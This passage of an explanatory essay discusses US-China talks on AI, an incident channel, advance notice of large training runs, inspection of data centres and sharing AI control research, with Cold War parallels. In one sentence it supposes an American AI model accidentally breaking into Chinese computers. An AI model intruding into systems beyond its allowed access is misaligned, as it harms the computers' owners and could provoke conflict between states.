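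The two countries kept competing before and after the talks. Three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. After the trip, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

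The incident channel is the most useful result so far because it does not require either side to trust the other's intentions. If an American model accidentally broke into Chinese computers, the US government would want China to know that it was not an attack. Telling China through the channel could prevent a war without slowing either country's project.

In early December Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was preparing to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, at its summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi also expected to meet. He hopes to agree a pact on AI standards when the group meets in Manchester in November 2027, and will need American and Chinese approval for it. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, he is expected to avoid any substantial move in Miami.

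### What would make restraint credible

A promise persuades a rival when keeping it would be much harder for a government that secretly meant to race than for one that meant to show restraint. For example, China could close an advanced project at a state laboratory and invite foreigners to confirm the closure, or the United States could delay a military system it had already paid for. But Nixon's decision on biological weapons shows that a government can make a sincere sacrifice and still fail to convince its rival, so the rival also needs a way to check that the promise is being kept.

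Governments could start modestly by giving each other advance notice of large training runs. Each would tell the other when a laboratory planned a run above an agreed amount of computing, where it would take place, and how the laboratory would test the result. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. Notice would not limit training, but if one side discovered a large run it had not been told about, that would be strong evidence of bad faith. The threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. If their efficiency doubled every year, after three years a run an eighth of the size could produce the same system.

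Inspectors could compare these declarations with the chips installed, the electricity used and the chips' records. They would need to go inside, because a data centre that serves customers can draw as much power as one that trains a new model. If each visit had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run, four visits would expose it about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). That might be enough if the other side could still catch up, but not if the hidden run led quickly to a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no inspector could track.

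They put more hope in sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state that shared its methods for controlling AI would likewise make an accident abroad less likely and signal that it did not want a race. But better control also makes a ruler who fears AGI more willing to build it, so sharing could make a foreign AGI more likely as well as safer.

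A secretive one-party state has strong reasons to refuse inspection. The data centres that train its models may also run its censorship and police surveillance, and inspectors' notes on their layout would help saboteurs. Khrushchev rejected an American proposal for mutual aerial inspection in 1955 as spying. Secrecy can also hide weakness. A few years later, inspectors would have shown that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were false, and China's leaders may not want Washington to know exactly how few good chips they have.

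Even a sincere leadership might not be able to keep its promises. During China's campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their factories, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city that had invested in an AI laboratory could mislead foreign inspectors in similar ways.

Democracies resist inspection too. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its companies' secrets, and American AI companies have more valuable secrets to protect.

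One-party states have sometimes accepted inspectors. China lets the International Atomic Energy Agency into some of its civilian nuclear sites. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles and allowed Americans to inspect Soviet bases and watch the gates of a missile factory. The inspections worked, but the Soviet Union collapsed four years later, and Chinese leaders who have studied that collapse may regard Gorbachev's openness as a mistake.
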